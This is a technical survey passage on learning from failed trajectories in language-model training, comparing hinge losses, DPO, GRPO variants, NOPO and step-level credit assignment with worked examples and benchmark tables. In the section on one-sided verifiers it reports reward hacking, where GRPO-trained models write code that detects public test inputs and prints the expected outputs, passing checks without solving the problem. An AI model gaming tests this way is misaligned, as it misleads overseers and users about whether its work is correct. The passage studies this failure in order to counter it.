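| Starting policy | 0.900 | 0.740 |
| Plain hinge alone, δ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.639 |
| Reference hinge alone, δ = 1 | 0.961 | 0.776 |
| Success conditioning | 0.973 | 0.784 |
| Either hinge with δ = 5, plus imitation with λ = 20 | 0.987 | 0.792 |

The plain hinge makes the policy worse. The starting gap in log-probability is log 9, or 2.2, which already exceeds the margin of 1. Pairs that favour the better action therefore have no gradient, while the misleading pairs keep reducing the gap until it reaches 1. With imitation added, the result at this margin is still worse than the starting policy until λ reaches about 0.26.

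The reference hinge measures the gap from where the policy started, so the same margin widens the gap from 2.2 to 3.2. Sarangi and Sinha proved that its optimum is never worse than the starting policy, whatever δ and λ are, even in tasks with several steps. This holds because, at the optimum, a better action's probability is multiplied by at least as large a factor as a worse action's. The reference hinge can still do worse than success conditioning. With two actions, it does so for every λ whenever δ is smaller than the log of the ratio of their success rates, which here is log 4, or 1.39.

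In one-step tasks, both hinges beat success conditioning if δ and λ are large enough and the actions that sometimes succeed don't all have the same success rate. With a large margin, the hinge is active on every pair and becomes linear. If every action sometimes succeeds, the optimum is then

[(λ + 1) · π⁺ − π⁻] / λ

where π⁻ = π(1 − Q)/(1 − V) is the policy that imitates failures. The contrast subtracts some of the failures' behaviour from the successes', much as SafeDICE subtracts bad demonstrations from a mixture. Sarangi and Sinha show that this policy solves Russo's trust-region problem with a larger radius. It improves on success conditioning by the variance of the success rates divided by λV(1 − V), which is 0.008 in the table.

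A smaller λ gives a larger gain, down to a limit below which the formula would make some probability negative. That limit is 10.4 in the table's example but only 0.02 for Russo's two arms. For those arms, λ = 0.025 and a margin of 3 raise the better arm's probability to 0.905, compared with 0.505 under success conditioning. The success rate rises to 0.504, which closes about 80% of the gap to always choosing the better arm, while success conditioning closes almost none of it. But dividing by such a small λ multiplies the difference between π⁺ and π⁻ by 40, along with any sampling error in it. The gain is real only if there are enough trajectories to tell a 49.5% success rate from a 50.5% one.

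Which hinge is better depends on the starting policy. In one-step tasks, the reference hinge does at least as well when the policy already gives better actions higher probabilities, and the plain hinge does at least as well when the policy gives them lower probabilities. If the policy in the table had started with a probability of 0.1 on the better action, the plain hinge with δ = 1 would have raised it to 0.731, while the reference hinge would have raised it to 0.232.

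DPO's smooth loss has a similar weakness. If a policy starts out equally likely to choose either of two actions, with success rates of 80% and 20%, DPO plus imitation ends up with a lower success rate than success conditioning whenever β is above 2, whatever the weight on imitation. Adding a margin fixes this. The problem doesn't arise in this example at the common setting of β = 0.1.

### When every response is right or wrong

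All these gains depend on outcomes varying randomly for the same response. If a verifier always passes or always fails a given response, as when it checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, then Q is 1 or 0 for every complete response. Success conditioning then removes every wrong response and succeeds 100% of the time, provided the starting policy sometimes succeeds. Sarangi and Sinha show that adding either hinge, with any positive λ and any finite δ, leaves this optimum unchanged. Failed responses already have zero probability, so the contrast cannot reduce it further.

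In such tasks, failures can help only because data is limited, optimisation is imperfect or the network can't represent the ideal policy. Russo proved that a language model's success rate lies within √(Δ/2) of the ideal, where Δ is how far the model's average loss on a whole successful response exceeds the lowest possible. Guaranteeing a success rate within 10 percentage points of the ideal requires Δ to be 0.02 or less, which for a 200-token response is 0.0001 per token. Training on a few thousand problems and testing on new ones gives a far larger Δ, so failures could still help a great deal, though the theory doesn't show how much.

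### When one choice leads to another

In a task with several steps, an action's success rate depends on the policy's later actions, which training also changes. Sarangi and Sinha use this to construct a task in which success conditioning beats both hinges at every finite λ and every δ.

In the main part of the example, the policy first chooses between two actions. One ends the episode at once and succeeds 90% of the time. The other leads to a second choice, between an option that always succeeds and one that always fails. The starting policy chooses evenly between the first two actions and picks the right option at the second choice only 10% of the time. Success conditioning produces a policy that takes the immediate action with probability 0.9 and always makes the right second choice, so its success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91.

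Adding a hinge with δ = 3 and λ = 16 raises the immediate action's probability to 0.95, because that action looked much better under the starting policy. But the second choice is now always right, which makes the immediate action the worse of the two, so the success rate falls to 0.905. The full counterexample adds another starting state, where a small margin causes the harm instead.

The loss in this example is tiny, and nobody has shown how often such losses happen in practice. But because they can happen, the one-step guarantees don't carry over to agents and robots, whose early decisions depend on later skills that are still improving. Collecting new trajectories after each update would reveal that the second route now works (see "Training on the policy's own successes and failures").

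### Expected reward and ranking

A search engine returns a list, so the order in which a policy ranks its options matters as well as the probability it gives the best one. The plain hinge in the table cut the success rate from 0.740 to 0.639 but still ranked the better action first. For the policy that started with 10% on the better action, the plain hinge also ranked that action first, but the reference hinge (0.232) and success conditioning (0.308) did not.

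Sarangi and Sinha proved a general version for one-step tasks. With any positive λ, the plain hinge never misorders a pair of actions that success conditioning orders correctly. The reference hinge has this guarantee only when δ and λ are large.

They tested both losses on MS MARCO, a search dataset with 8.84 million passages. A BART-large model generated short identifiers for passages that might answer a query, and a separate ranking model scored those passages. The scores were graded rather than right or wrong, which is the case where the theory predicts a gain. Training started from three checkpoints of the same model. The table covers the earliest and the last, with the expected reward of a randomly sampled identifier and the average reward of the results returned by beam search, which is closer to what a user would see:

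| Training | Expected reward, early | Expected reward, final | Search results, early | Search results, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
| Imitating successes | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.386 | 0.454 |
| Plain hinge plus imitation | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.507 |
| Reference hinge plus imitation | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.470 | 0.515 |

Imitation alone raised the expected reward but made the search results slightly worse, and adding failures improved both. The hinge results are the best of 45 combinations of δ and λ, chosen on validation data, which favours them somewhat. But they beat imitation by about 0.03 or more everywhere, with standard errors of about 0.001. The choice between the two hinges mattered much less. In theory, the reference hinge's advantage in expected reward depends on how well the starting model already ranks its options, but the measured advantages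 are too small to test this (0.001 at the early checkpoint and 0.002 at the final one).

The settings that were best for ranking were not the best for expected reward. Sarangi and Sinha also measured ranking by recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results. A small margin with little imitation gave high recall but low expected reward, while larger margins with a moderate amount of imitation did well on both.

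### Wrong answers in mathematics

Two studies from 2024 had already found large gains from failures in mathematics, where final answers are right or wrong and the ideal optimum leaves nothing to gain. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained on the DPO loss plus a likelihood term on the correct solution, divided by its length. They then repeated the process with the new model:

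| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% |
| Imitating the dataset's human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Imitating correct solutions from the pairs | 65.2% |
| DPO plus likelihood, one round | 73.1% |
| DPO plus likelihood, four rounds | 81.6% |

The likelihood curves suggest that imitation fell short because training on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much. Exact success conditioning would have reduced the probability of incorrect solutions to zero, but right and wrong solutions to the same problem share most of their wording, and the network had not learned to separate them. DPO alone had the opposite problem of lowering the probability of correct solutions. The combined loss raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

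Doubling the number of pairs raised the first round's score from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round of training reached 78.0%. With the set of problems fixed, the next two rounds added 3.1 and then 0.5 points.

Other papers have since adopted this recipe. *LegalDrill* (2026), which trains small models for legal reasoning, cites several that use repeated rounds of DPO in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the combined loss as the standard fix for DPO on reasoning tasks and gives its settings in the training library TRL. As in the refusal experiments, the likelihood term probably helps because the preferred responses mostly come from the model itself.

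Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, found that the effect of training on failures depends on how they enter the loss. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on them. Training a small model on its own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the data from the larger models. But adding more of these solutions for a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping or did harm, because some reached the right answer despite a wrong or irrelevant step, and the model learned to copy those steps.

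Failures can correct this, because a bad step leads to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Standard DPO on whole solutions made little use of this difference, and its accuracy hardly improved as the number of problems grew. Setlur and colleagues cut each failed solution off at the first step from which the model could no longer expect to recover, and used the shortened solution as the rejected response (see "Which steps of a long trajectory get the credit or blame"). This improved accuracy about as much as using eight times the data. That gain is smaller than it sounds, because accuracy rose slowly with extra data in these experiments. On the curves Setlur and colleagues fitted, eight times the data means about 27% fewer errors on GSM8K and 10% fewer on the harder MATH problems.

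## Training on the policy's own successes and failures

Pang, Yuan and colleagues had their model write new solutions before each round of training. Online methods instead draw new responses from the current policy throughout training. The best-known one for pass/fail rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

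### A contrast inside every group

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G responses, and a verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Earlier methods train a second network to predict the average reward, whereas GRPO calculates it from the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage (for finer credit, see "Which steps of a long trajectory get the credit or blame"). Each response's score is the average of π/π_old over its tokens, where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. Training maximises the average of advantage times score, usually with a KL penalty. GRPO also limits the ratios, typically to at most 1.2 for tokens in successes and at least 0.8 for tokens in failures. A token past its limit has no gradient until the next batch.

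If a share p of the group passes, the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)). A success then has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a failure −√(p/(1−p)). Multiplying each by its share of the group gives √(p(1−p)) for the successes and the same number with a minus sign for the failures, so the objective for one prompt is

√(p(1−p)) · [mean score of successes − mean score of failures]

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves this, along with a version for graded rewards.

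In a group of eight with two successes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. The two successes have a total weight of 0.433, or 0.217 each, and the six failures have the same total weight, or 0.072 each.

The factor in front is largest, at 0.5, when half the group passes. It is 0.33 when one response in eight passes and zero when all or none do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses this factor to relate GRPO to two variants. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to p(1−p), and DAPO discards the groups where the factor is zero. A prompt with one success in eight counts 66% as much as an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

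On hard problems, groups in which every response fails waste many samples. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 66% chance of containing no success. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that easy questions meanwhile get more responses than they need. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the policy written feedback on an all-failed group and let it try again. If every new attempt succeeds, they pair the new successes with the old failures in a loss much like DPO's. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.3% on eight benchmarks, against 39.6% for GRPO, though GRPO doesn't have the extra information in the feedback.

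### Fresh samples in the three-response case

When a verifier grades fresh samples, the unlabelled response doesn't stay unlabelled. The policy gives it half the time, and each time the verifier marks it. In a very large group, GRPO's average push on a response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage:

| | Good | Bad | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Push if the third response fails | +0.40 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
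| Push if the third response passes | +0.13 | −0.46 | +0.33 |

Fresh sampling also limits how hard training can push down a bad response that is already rare. Suppose the bad response has fallen to a probability of 0.01, and the third response, now at 0.79, also fails. The policy produces the bad response once in a hundred samples on average, so the average push on its logit is only −0.005. The direct log p penalty on a recorded copy would push the logit down with a force of 0.99 each time the response appeared in the data.

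### The same pairs as DPO, with different weights

The difference between the means of two sets equals the average difference over all pairs with one member from each set. In *When Right Meets Wrong*, Li, Lan and Qi (2026) write GRPO's objective as a sum over every success–failure pair in the group, each with weight √(p(1−p)) divided by the number of pairs. The group of eight has 12 such pairs, each with weight 0.036.

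*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, without the caps and with each response treated as a single action, the gradients of GRPO and DPO are both weighted averages of

∇ log π(τ⁺) − ∇ log π(τ⁻)

and all the weights are positive. However, DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank a pair correctly, while GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight, however far apart the two responses already are. The data differ too, since DPO trains on pairs that someone collected beforehand.

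Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, conclude from the shared form that GRPO is secretly DPO. Developers usually choose large groups because these estimate the average reward more accurately, but Wu and colleagues argue that the group's real purpose is to provide a contrast, which takes only two responses. Two responses by the same policy to the same prompt have correlated gradients, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and the best weighting, the difference has only 36% of the variance of the successful response's gradient alone. They add that the argument may fail where samples are unrelated, as in training from scratch.

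In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 if one response passes and the other fails, and zero otherwise. If the policy's pass rate on a prompt is p, a passing response is paired with a failing one with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage over many updates is 1 − p, and a failing response's is −p. These averages match Dr. GRPO's advantages, so groups of two give less weight than ordinary GRPO to very hard and very easy prompts.

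In Wu and colleagues' experiments, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. For the same number of responses, small groups are also nearly as likely to produce a contrast on hard problems. With a 5% success rate, a group of 16 contains both a success and a failure 56% of the time, and at least one of eight separate groups of two does 55% of the time. Instability is the more likely drawback. In tests on GSM8K, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that groups of four made the objective more volatile than larger groups did and let the policy drift further from the reference. A stronger KL penalty reduced the drift but slowed learning when it was too strong.

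Calling GRPO's objective "secretly DPO" goes too far. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a counterexample with four responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the first two, their advantages are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. If it contains all four, the same two responses have advantages of about 1.3 and 0.4, a difference of about 0.9. GRPO therefore pushes the second response down in the smaller group and up in the larger one. DPO can't behave like this, because its margin depends only on the prompt and the two responses in the pair. Gaikwad's procedure for comparing losses puts DPO in a class with nine other methods that have the same objective, and puts GRPO and KTO outside it.

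The counterexample is weaker when rewards are only pass or fail. A success then always has a positive advantage, every pair in the group has the same weight, and in a large group that weight depends only on the prompt's success rate. Gaikwad's framework allows weights that depend on the prompt. In groups of two or eight, the weight can vary by chance, but the more lasting difference from DPO is that GRPO's weight does not depend on how well the policy already separates the pair.

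### ConSPO: scoring responses by their likelihood

The 2026 paper with the proof of the contrastive form criticizes this uniform weight and GRPO's scores. A ratio measures how much a token's probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose training raises the probability of a success's tokens from 0.01 to 0.012 and lowers that of a failure's tokens from 0.5 to 0.4. The ratios, 1.2 and 0.8, have both reached their limits, so the update stops, although the failure's tokens are still 33 times as likely as the success's.

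The paper's replacement, ConSPO, scores a response by s, its average log-probability per token. It puts these scores into an InfoNCE loss (see "Learning from pairs: raising one trajectory above another"), in which each success competes with all the failures in its group:

−τ log [ exp((s⁺ − m)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − m)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ) ) ]

Here τ is a temperature, and m is a margin that rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 30% of training. The loss puts more weight on successes that score no higher than the failures, and on the failures that score highest.

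The extra weight on higher-scoring failures depends on the temperature, which is 10 in the main experiments. At that setting, a failure whose score is 0.3 above another's gets only 3% more weight. Scores in a group are unlikely to differ by much more than 0.3, since the same policy generated all the responses. Successes in a group therefore get nearly equal weights, and so do failures, as in GRPO. In the group of eight, the weights are about 0.43 for each success and 0.14 for each failure. The weights vary more between prompts, and ConSPO gives more weight to hard ones. With equal scores, the successes' total weight is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of failures. This is 0.88 when one response in eight passes and 0.5 when seven do, whereas GRPO gives 0.33 in both cases.

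The experiments used seven mathematics benchmarks: three years of the American AIME competition, the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, MATH500, AMC and OlympiadBench. The rivals included *DisCO* (2025), which also contrasts successes with failures but removes GRPO's dependence on the difficulty of the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for four starting models, the first three of which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output:

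| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 47.7% | 38.8% | 18.4% |
| GRPO | 40.0% | 55.1% | 49.1% | 30.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 39.0% | 55.3% | 49.9% | 31.9% |
| DisCO | 41.7% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 31.7% |
| ConSPO | 44.4% | 57.5% | 51.8% | 34.0% |

On a 32-billion-parameter model, ConSPO scored 63.0% and GRPO 60.2%. ConSPO beat GRPO in all five of these comparisons, by 2.4 to 4.4 points. Another variant, SAPO, came closer to ConSPO on the smallest model, with 42.8%. The scores are from each method's best checkpoint, which probably overstates their performance.

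The source of the gain is less clear. On the smallest model, going back to capped ratios lowered the average from 44.4% to 43.4%, and removing the margin lowered it to 44.1%. Replacing the InfoNCE loss with GRPO's difference of means lowered it most, to 42.7%. The paper takes this as evidence that weights that depend on the scores help. But the replacement also seems to have restored GRPO's weighting of prompts, so the change in how heavily hard problems are weighted may explain the drop equally well.

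### DisCO and REAL

In DisCO's own tests, log-likelihood scores also did slightly better than likelihood ratios. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with log-likelihood scores and 52.4% with likelihood ratios.

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, keep the ratios but treat the verifier's marks as classes to predict. Their method, REAL, scores each response by s, the average over its tokens of log(π/π_old), and minimises

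log(1 + Σ exp(−s/τ)) + log(1 + Σ exp(s/τ))

The first sum runs over the successes and the second over the failures, and τ is 0.5. The 1 in each term acts as an extra response with a score of zero, and the loss pushes the successes above that score and the failures below it. Without this anchor, the loss could fall while successes and failures both became less likely, as can happen with DPO. The anchor also gives the loss a gradient when every response in the group fails. Removing it lowered the average from 52.6% to 51.4%.

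Zhai and colleagues motivate REAL by a flaw in GRPO's gradient, which is proportional to the ratio π/π_old. If a token in a success has become less likely since sampling, it gets a weaker push when it should get a stronger one, and if a token in a failure has become more likely, it can dominate the update. This seems to matter little, because in their own measurements only 0.22% of the tokens in successes had fallen below 0.8 times their old probability, and 0.34% of those in failures had risen above 1.2 times.

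On the same six benchmarks, REAL averaged 52.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 43.1% for GRPO and 51.9% for GSPO, a GRPO variant that computes one ratio for the whole response. With a 7-billion-parameter model, REAL averaged 63.2%, GRPO 59.2% and GSPO 61.5%. REAL's large lead over GRPO on the smaller model depends partly on the training data. When trained on a different set of problems, GRPO averaged 47.3% and REAL 52.3%. DisCO's 53.3% comes from a separate paper, but these results give no reason to think that REAL is better than DisCO.

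### Learning from failures alone

Training on bad examples alone worked poorly for TraC and UNIQ, which had fixed datasets. Fresh samples change this. Return to the three-response case, with the third response failing. The table shows the push on each logit when training either adds log p for a sampled success or subtracts it for a sampled failure:

| | Good | Bad | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gives the good response (20% of samples) | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
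| Policy gives the bad response (30%) | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Policy gives the third response (50%) | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average effect of the successes | +0.16 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Average effect of the failures | +0.16 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

The last two rows are identical because the chance of failure is one minus the chance of success, so lowering one raises the other. Penalising the bad response mostly raises the probability of the third response, as it does offline. But the policy then samples the third response more often, and the verifier rejects it too. Training on a fixed set of failures containing only the bad response would never penalise the third.

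The equality holds for averages over the policy's own samples, but a real update uses only a few responses, so rewarding successes and penalising failures have different effects. Rewarding one correct solution takes probability from everything else, including other correct solutions that the policy didn't happen to write, whereas penalising a wrong one makes those alternatives slightly more likely. This fits the main finding of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) that penalising incorrect responses can improve reasoning while keeping the model's answers varied. The paper also introduced a compromise, w-Reinforce, which gives successes a small weight (0.1 in later tests) and failures a weight of 1.

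*NFT* (2025) develops a similar method from supervised learning. Negative-aware fine-tuning lets a model learn from its own wrong answers in mathematics without a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It clearly beat supervised baselines and performed about as well as GRPO. The paper also proves that the two methods are equivalent when every update uses responses from the current policy.

### Verifiers that are reliable only when they reject

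Both halves of the signal are equally trustworthy only if the verifier is right in both directions. Many cheap checks are not. A program that fails a unit test has a bug, but one that passes two tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call such verifiers one-sided and measured three kinds. For code they used the public tests that come with each problem. For the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic they checked that an answer had the right format and allowed values, without reading the clues. For mathematics they asked the model itself to look for a concrete error in its solution. These are the results for Qwen3-4B before training:

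| Benchmark | Rejected responses that are wrong | Passed responses that are wrong | Wrong responses that the verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (code) | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The first four entries in the rejection column are 100% by construction, because a correct answer has to pass those checks. The OlympiadBench entry is measured, and it is a good result for a model checking its own work.

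GRPO rewards incorrect programs that pass the tests as much as correct ones. For example, a program can recognise the public test inputs and print the expected outputs. This isn't hard to write for CodeContests, which has 1.9 public tests per problem on average. If 5% of a policy's programs are correct, 5% use this trick and 90% fail, the correct programs and the ones using the trick all get an advantage of 3. The same trick works on every problem, so each success reinforces it everywhere, while each correct solution depends on reasoning about one problem. The pass rate can then rise without the programs getting better. After GRPO training on CodeContests, a larger share of the passing programs was wrong than before, and the public tests caught a smaller share of the wrong programs.

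Xu and colleagues' method, negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), therefore never rewards a pass directly. It applies the NPO loss, the fading penalty from machine unlearning (see "Where probability goes when a bad trajectory is pushed down"), to the rejected responses, and multiplies the group's total by the share that passed:

(c/G) · (1/G) · Σ L_NPO(τ), summed over the rejected responses

where c is the number of passes. The reference policy is the frozen starting model and β is 0.1. A group with no passes has a weight of zero, because rejections alone give no hint of where the probability should go. In the group of eight with two passes, each rejected response starts with a weight of 0.25/8, or 0.031. Dr. GRPO gives a failure the same weight, apart from how each method handles length. NOPO's first step is thus close to Dr. GRPO with the successes left out.

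By the argument in the previous table, leaving out the passing programs doesn't change the average direction of that first step. Penalising rejections raises the pass rate on average, for false passes as well as correct ones. Any protection against false passes must come from the way the penalty fades and from finite sampling, because NOPO never reinforces the particular tricks that turned up in a batch. In practice there was some protection, as the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% after NOPO training on CodeContests.

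Xu and colleagues trained on each benchmark with the one-sided verifier and tested with full answers or test suites. Their main measure was pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 responses is correct. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO, 50.7% with w-Reinforce and 52.9% with NOPO. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 44.9%, 48.3%, 48.8% and 52.1%. NOPO was best in every pairing of model and benchmark except Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, where the verifier caught only 9% of wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from.

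The number of attempts matters a great deal to this ranking. For Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, the results were:

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| w-Reinforce | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With one attempt, GRPO scores far higher than NOPO, which barely improves on the starting model and falls slightly below it on LiveCodeBench (25.3% against 26.0%). NOPO's advantage is in finding a correct answer somewhere among many, which helps only if someone can then pick it out, and a one-sided verifier can't do this reliably. The problem is manageable on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, where more than three-quarters of the starting model's programs that passed the public tests were correct. It would be much worse on TACO and ZebraLogic, where most of the passing answers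 were wrong.

These main results also come from training and testing on the same problems, though the training used only the partial checks. The transfer tests are better evidence. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B averaged 29.5% with NOPO and 27.7% with w-Reinforce on three other coding benchmarks, given 16 attempts per problem. GRPO's gains did not carry over to these benchmarks, where the model averaged 23.7% before training and 23.3% after it.

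The group weight accounts for part of the improvement. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on TACO and tested it on three other coding benchmarks. Plain negative reinforcement averaged 38.7%, the NPO loss without the group weight 38.5%, and NOPO 41.4%. Without the weight, groups in which every attempt fails get the strongest push, and such groups are common on hard problems. Long training on mostly negative signals can still make the policy's output increasingly random. Xu and colleagues monitored every run for this and, where it happened, used the last checkpoint saved before it began.

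## Which steps of a long trajectory get the credit or blame

Setlur and colleagues made failed solutions more useful for training by cutting them off at the decisive step. Cutting helps because a label on a whole trajectory applies to every step in it. Suppose an agent has to buy a blue shirt in size medium online. In its first seven steps, it searches, filters the results and opens the right page. At step eight it selects size large, and in the last two steps it adds the shirt to the basket and pays. A verifier marks the run as a failure, so the seven correct steps are labelled as failures too.

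The run's log-probability is the sum of its ten steps' log-probabilities, so a penalty on the run pushes every step down with equal force. The table shows how the downward push divides up, depending on the training data:

| Training data | Steps 1–7 (correct) | Step 8 (mistake) | Steps 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed run alone | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| A pair with a success that has the same first seven steps | 0% | 33% | 67% |
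| A pair of alternatives for step eight only | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, both runs take the same actions in the same states for the first seven steps. Those steps add the same amount to both log-ratio scores, so they cancel when the DPO loss subtracts one score from the other, and they get neither credit nor blame.

With unpaired labels, the pushes on shared steps don't cancel like this. Suppose the data contain one success and three failures, all with the same opening. At the start of training, trajectory classification with equal weights pushes each opening step up by 0.5 for the success and down by 0.5 for each failure. The net push is −1, so the opening becomes less likely, although the only success depended on it. DPO would pair the success with each failure, and the pushes on the opening would cancel within each pair. Even with one success and one failure, the unpaired pushes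 balance only while the two scores sum to zero. If the success's score has risen to 0.5 and the failure's has fallen to −2, the upward push is 0.38 and the downward push is 0.12, so the opening becomes more likely.

### Lucky successes

A run can also succeed despite a poor choice if the environment is random. In the earlier example of two equally likely actions with success rates of 80% and 20%, one success in five comes from the worse action. A policy that imitates the successes will choose that action a fifth of the time, and 80% of those attempts will fail. The problem is worse with little data, because a risky action that happened to work in the only recorded success gets full credit.

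Luck also affects which states the training data cover. Suppose a shop's payment service breaks down in half of all runs, and the agent completes 90% of purchases when it works and 10% when it doesn't. Only one successful run in ten shows how to cope with a breakdown, but the trained policy will face one in half of its runs. Russo warns against confusing the states in successful trajectories with the states the imitating policy will reach, because the policy can copy the actions but not the luck. The two coincide in deterministic settings such as text generation.

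A related problem with DPO on whole runs is that its derivation raises the probability of every high-reward trajectory, including the part of that probability that depends on the environment, which no policy can change. A single pair of runs also can't show whether an outcome came from luck or skill. Showing that requires averaging the outcomes of several runs from the same point.

### How GRPO scores shared openings

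GRPO does some of this averaging, although it gives every token in a response the same advantage. When several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, their pushes on that opening add up to

(number of responses that share it) × (their average reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model, which scores individual steps. The implicit score of an opening is the average outcome of the responses that begin with it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that averages over all the group's tokens.

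Suppose four of eight attempts at the shirt task share the seven-step opening, and one of those four succeeds. If the other four attempts all fail, the success rate is 25% for attempts with the opening and 12.5% for the whole group, and the opening's total push is +1.5. If the other four all succeed, the total is −3.1. If all eight attempts share the opening, the total is zero.

Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics to check how often responses overlap. In 99.8% of groups of six responses, there was an opening that only some of the responses shared. One extra token in common is enough to count, so this figure doesn't measure how much of a response gets finer credit. The overlap grew during training.

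They also object to the first factor in the formula. In their example, the best response in a group of six shares its opening with two responses that score zero. The opening's average score is below the group's, so GRPO lowers its probability, and the effect is tripled because three responses share it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides by the number of responses that share each token, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

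The problem resembles Sarangi and Sinha's multi-step counterexample, in which an early choice looks bad only because the policy hasn't yet learned what to do next. Sullivan and Koller built a small test of this kind, in which a model turns left or right four times. One path earns 1, the other paths with the same first turn earn −1, and the rest earn 0.7. At the end of training, GRPO never took the best path, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time.

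The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With a KL penalty, GRPO raised the average to 53.9% and λ-GRPO raised it to 57.4%. Without the penalty, GRPO lowered the average to 48.4%, while λ-GRPO raised it to 55.8%. A small Llama model gained from switching from GRPO to λ-GRPO only without the penalty. Some of the benchmarks are small, and the uncertainty on AIME is about nine points, so the evidence for λ-GRPO is suggestive at best.

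### Pairing whole runs or single steps

Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO) applies DPO to whole runs by language-model agents. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first trained an agent to imitate expert runs. The agent then attempted each training task once, and they paired its run with the expert's whenever the two rewards differed. After training on these pairs, the agent could collect more failures for another round.

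They used three simulations: WebShop (online shopping), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with unfamiliar test tasks in the last two columns:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Also imitating the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
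| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

After initial gains, ETO's rewards began to fall in the third round on WebShop and ScienceWorld and in the second on ALFWorld, probably because the tasks and expert runs stayed the same. ETO also needed a competent starting policy. Without behavioral cloning first, it lowered the untrained model's WebShop reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Training the untrained model to imitate its own successes raised the reward to 48.4, and adding ETO after that raised it to 51.2.

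Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed run as wrong from its first step. They also tried judging individual steps. They replayed the expert's run up to some step, let the agent take the next one, and judged that step by the final reward. With the same settings, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β raised it to 62.8, slightly below cloning, and a mixture of step pairs and whole-run pairs reached 64.3. They suspect that the step labels were inaccurate.

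Such labels can be very noisy. If one step leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, comparing a single outcome of each ranks the steps wrongly in 31% of the cases that aren't ties. With 16 outcomes of each, that rate is about 10%.

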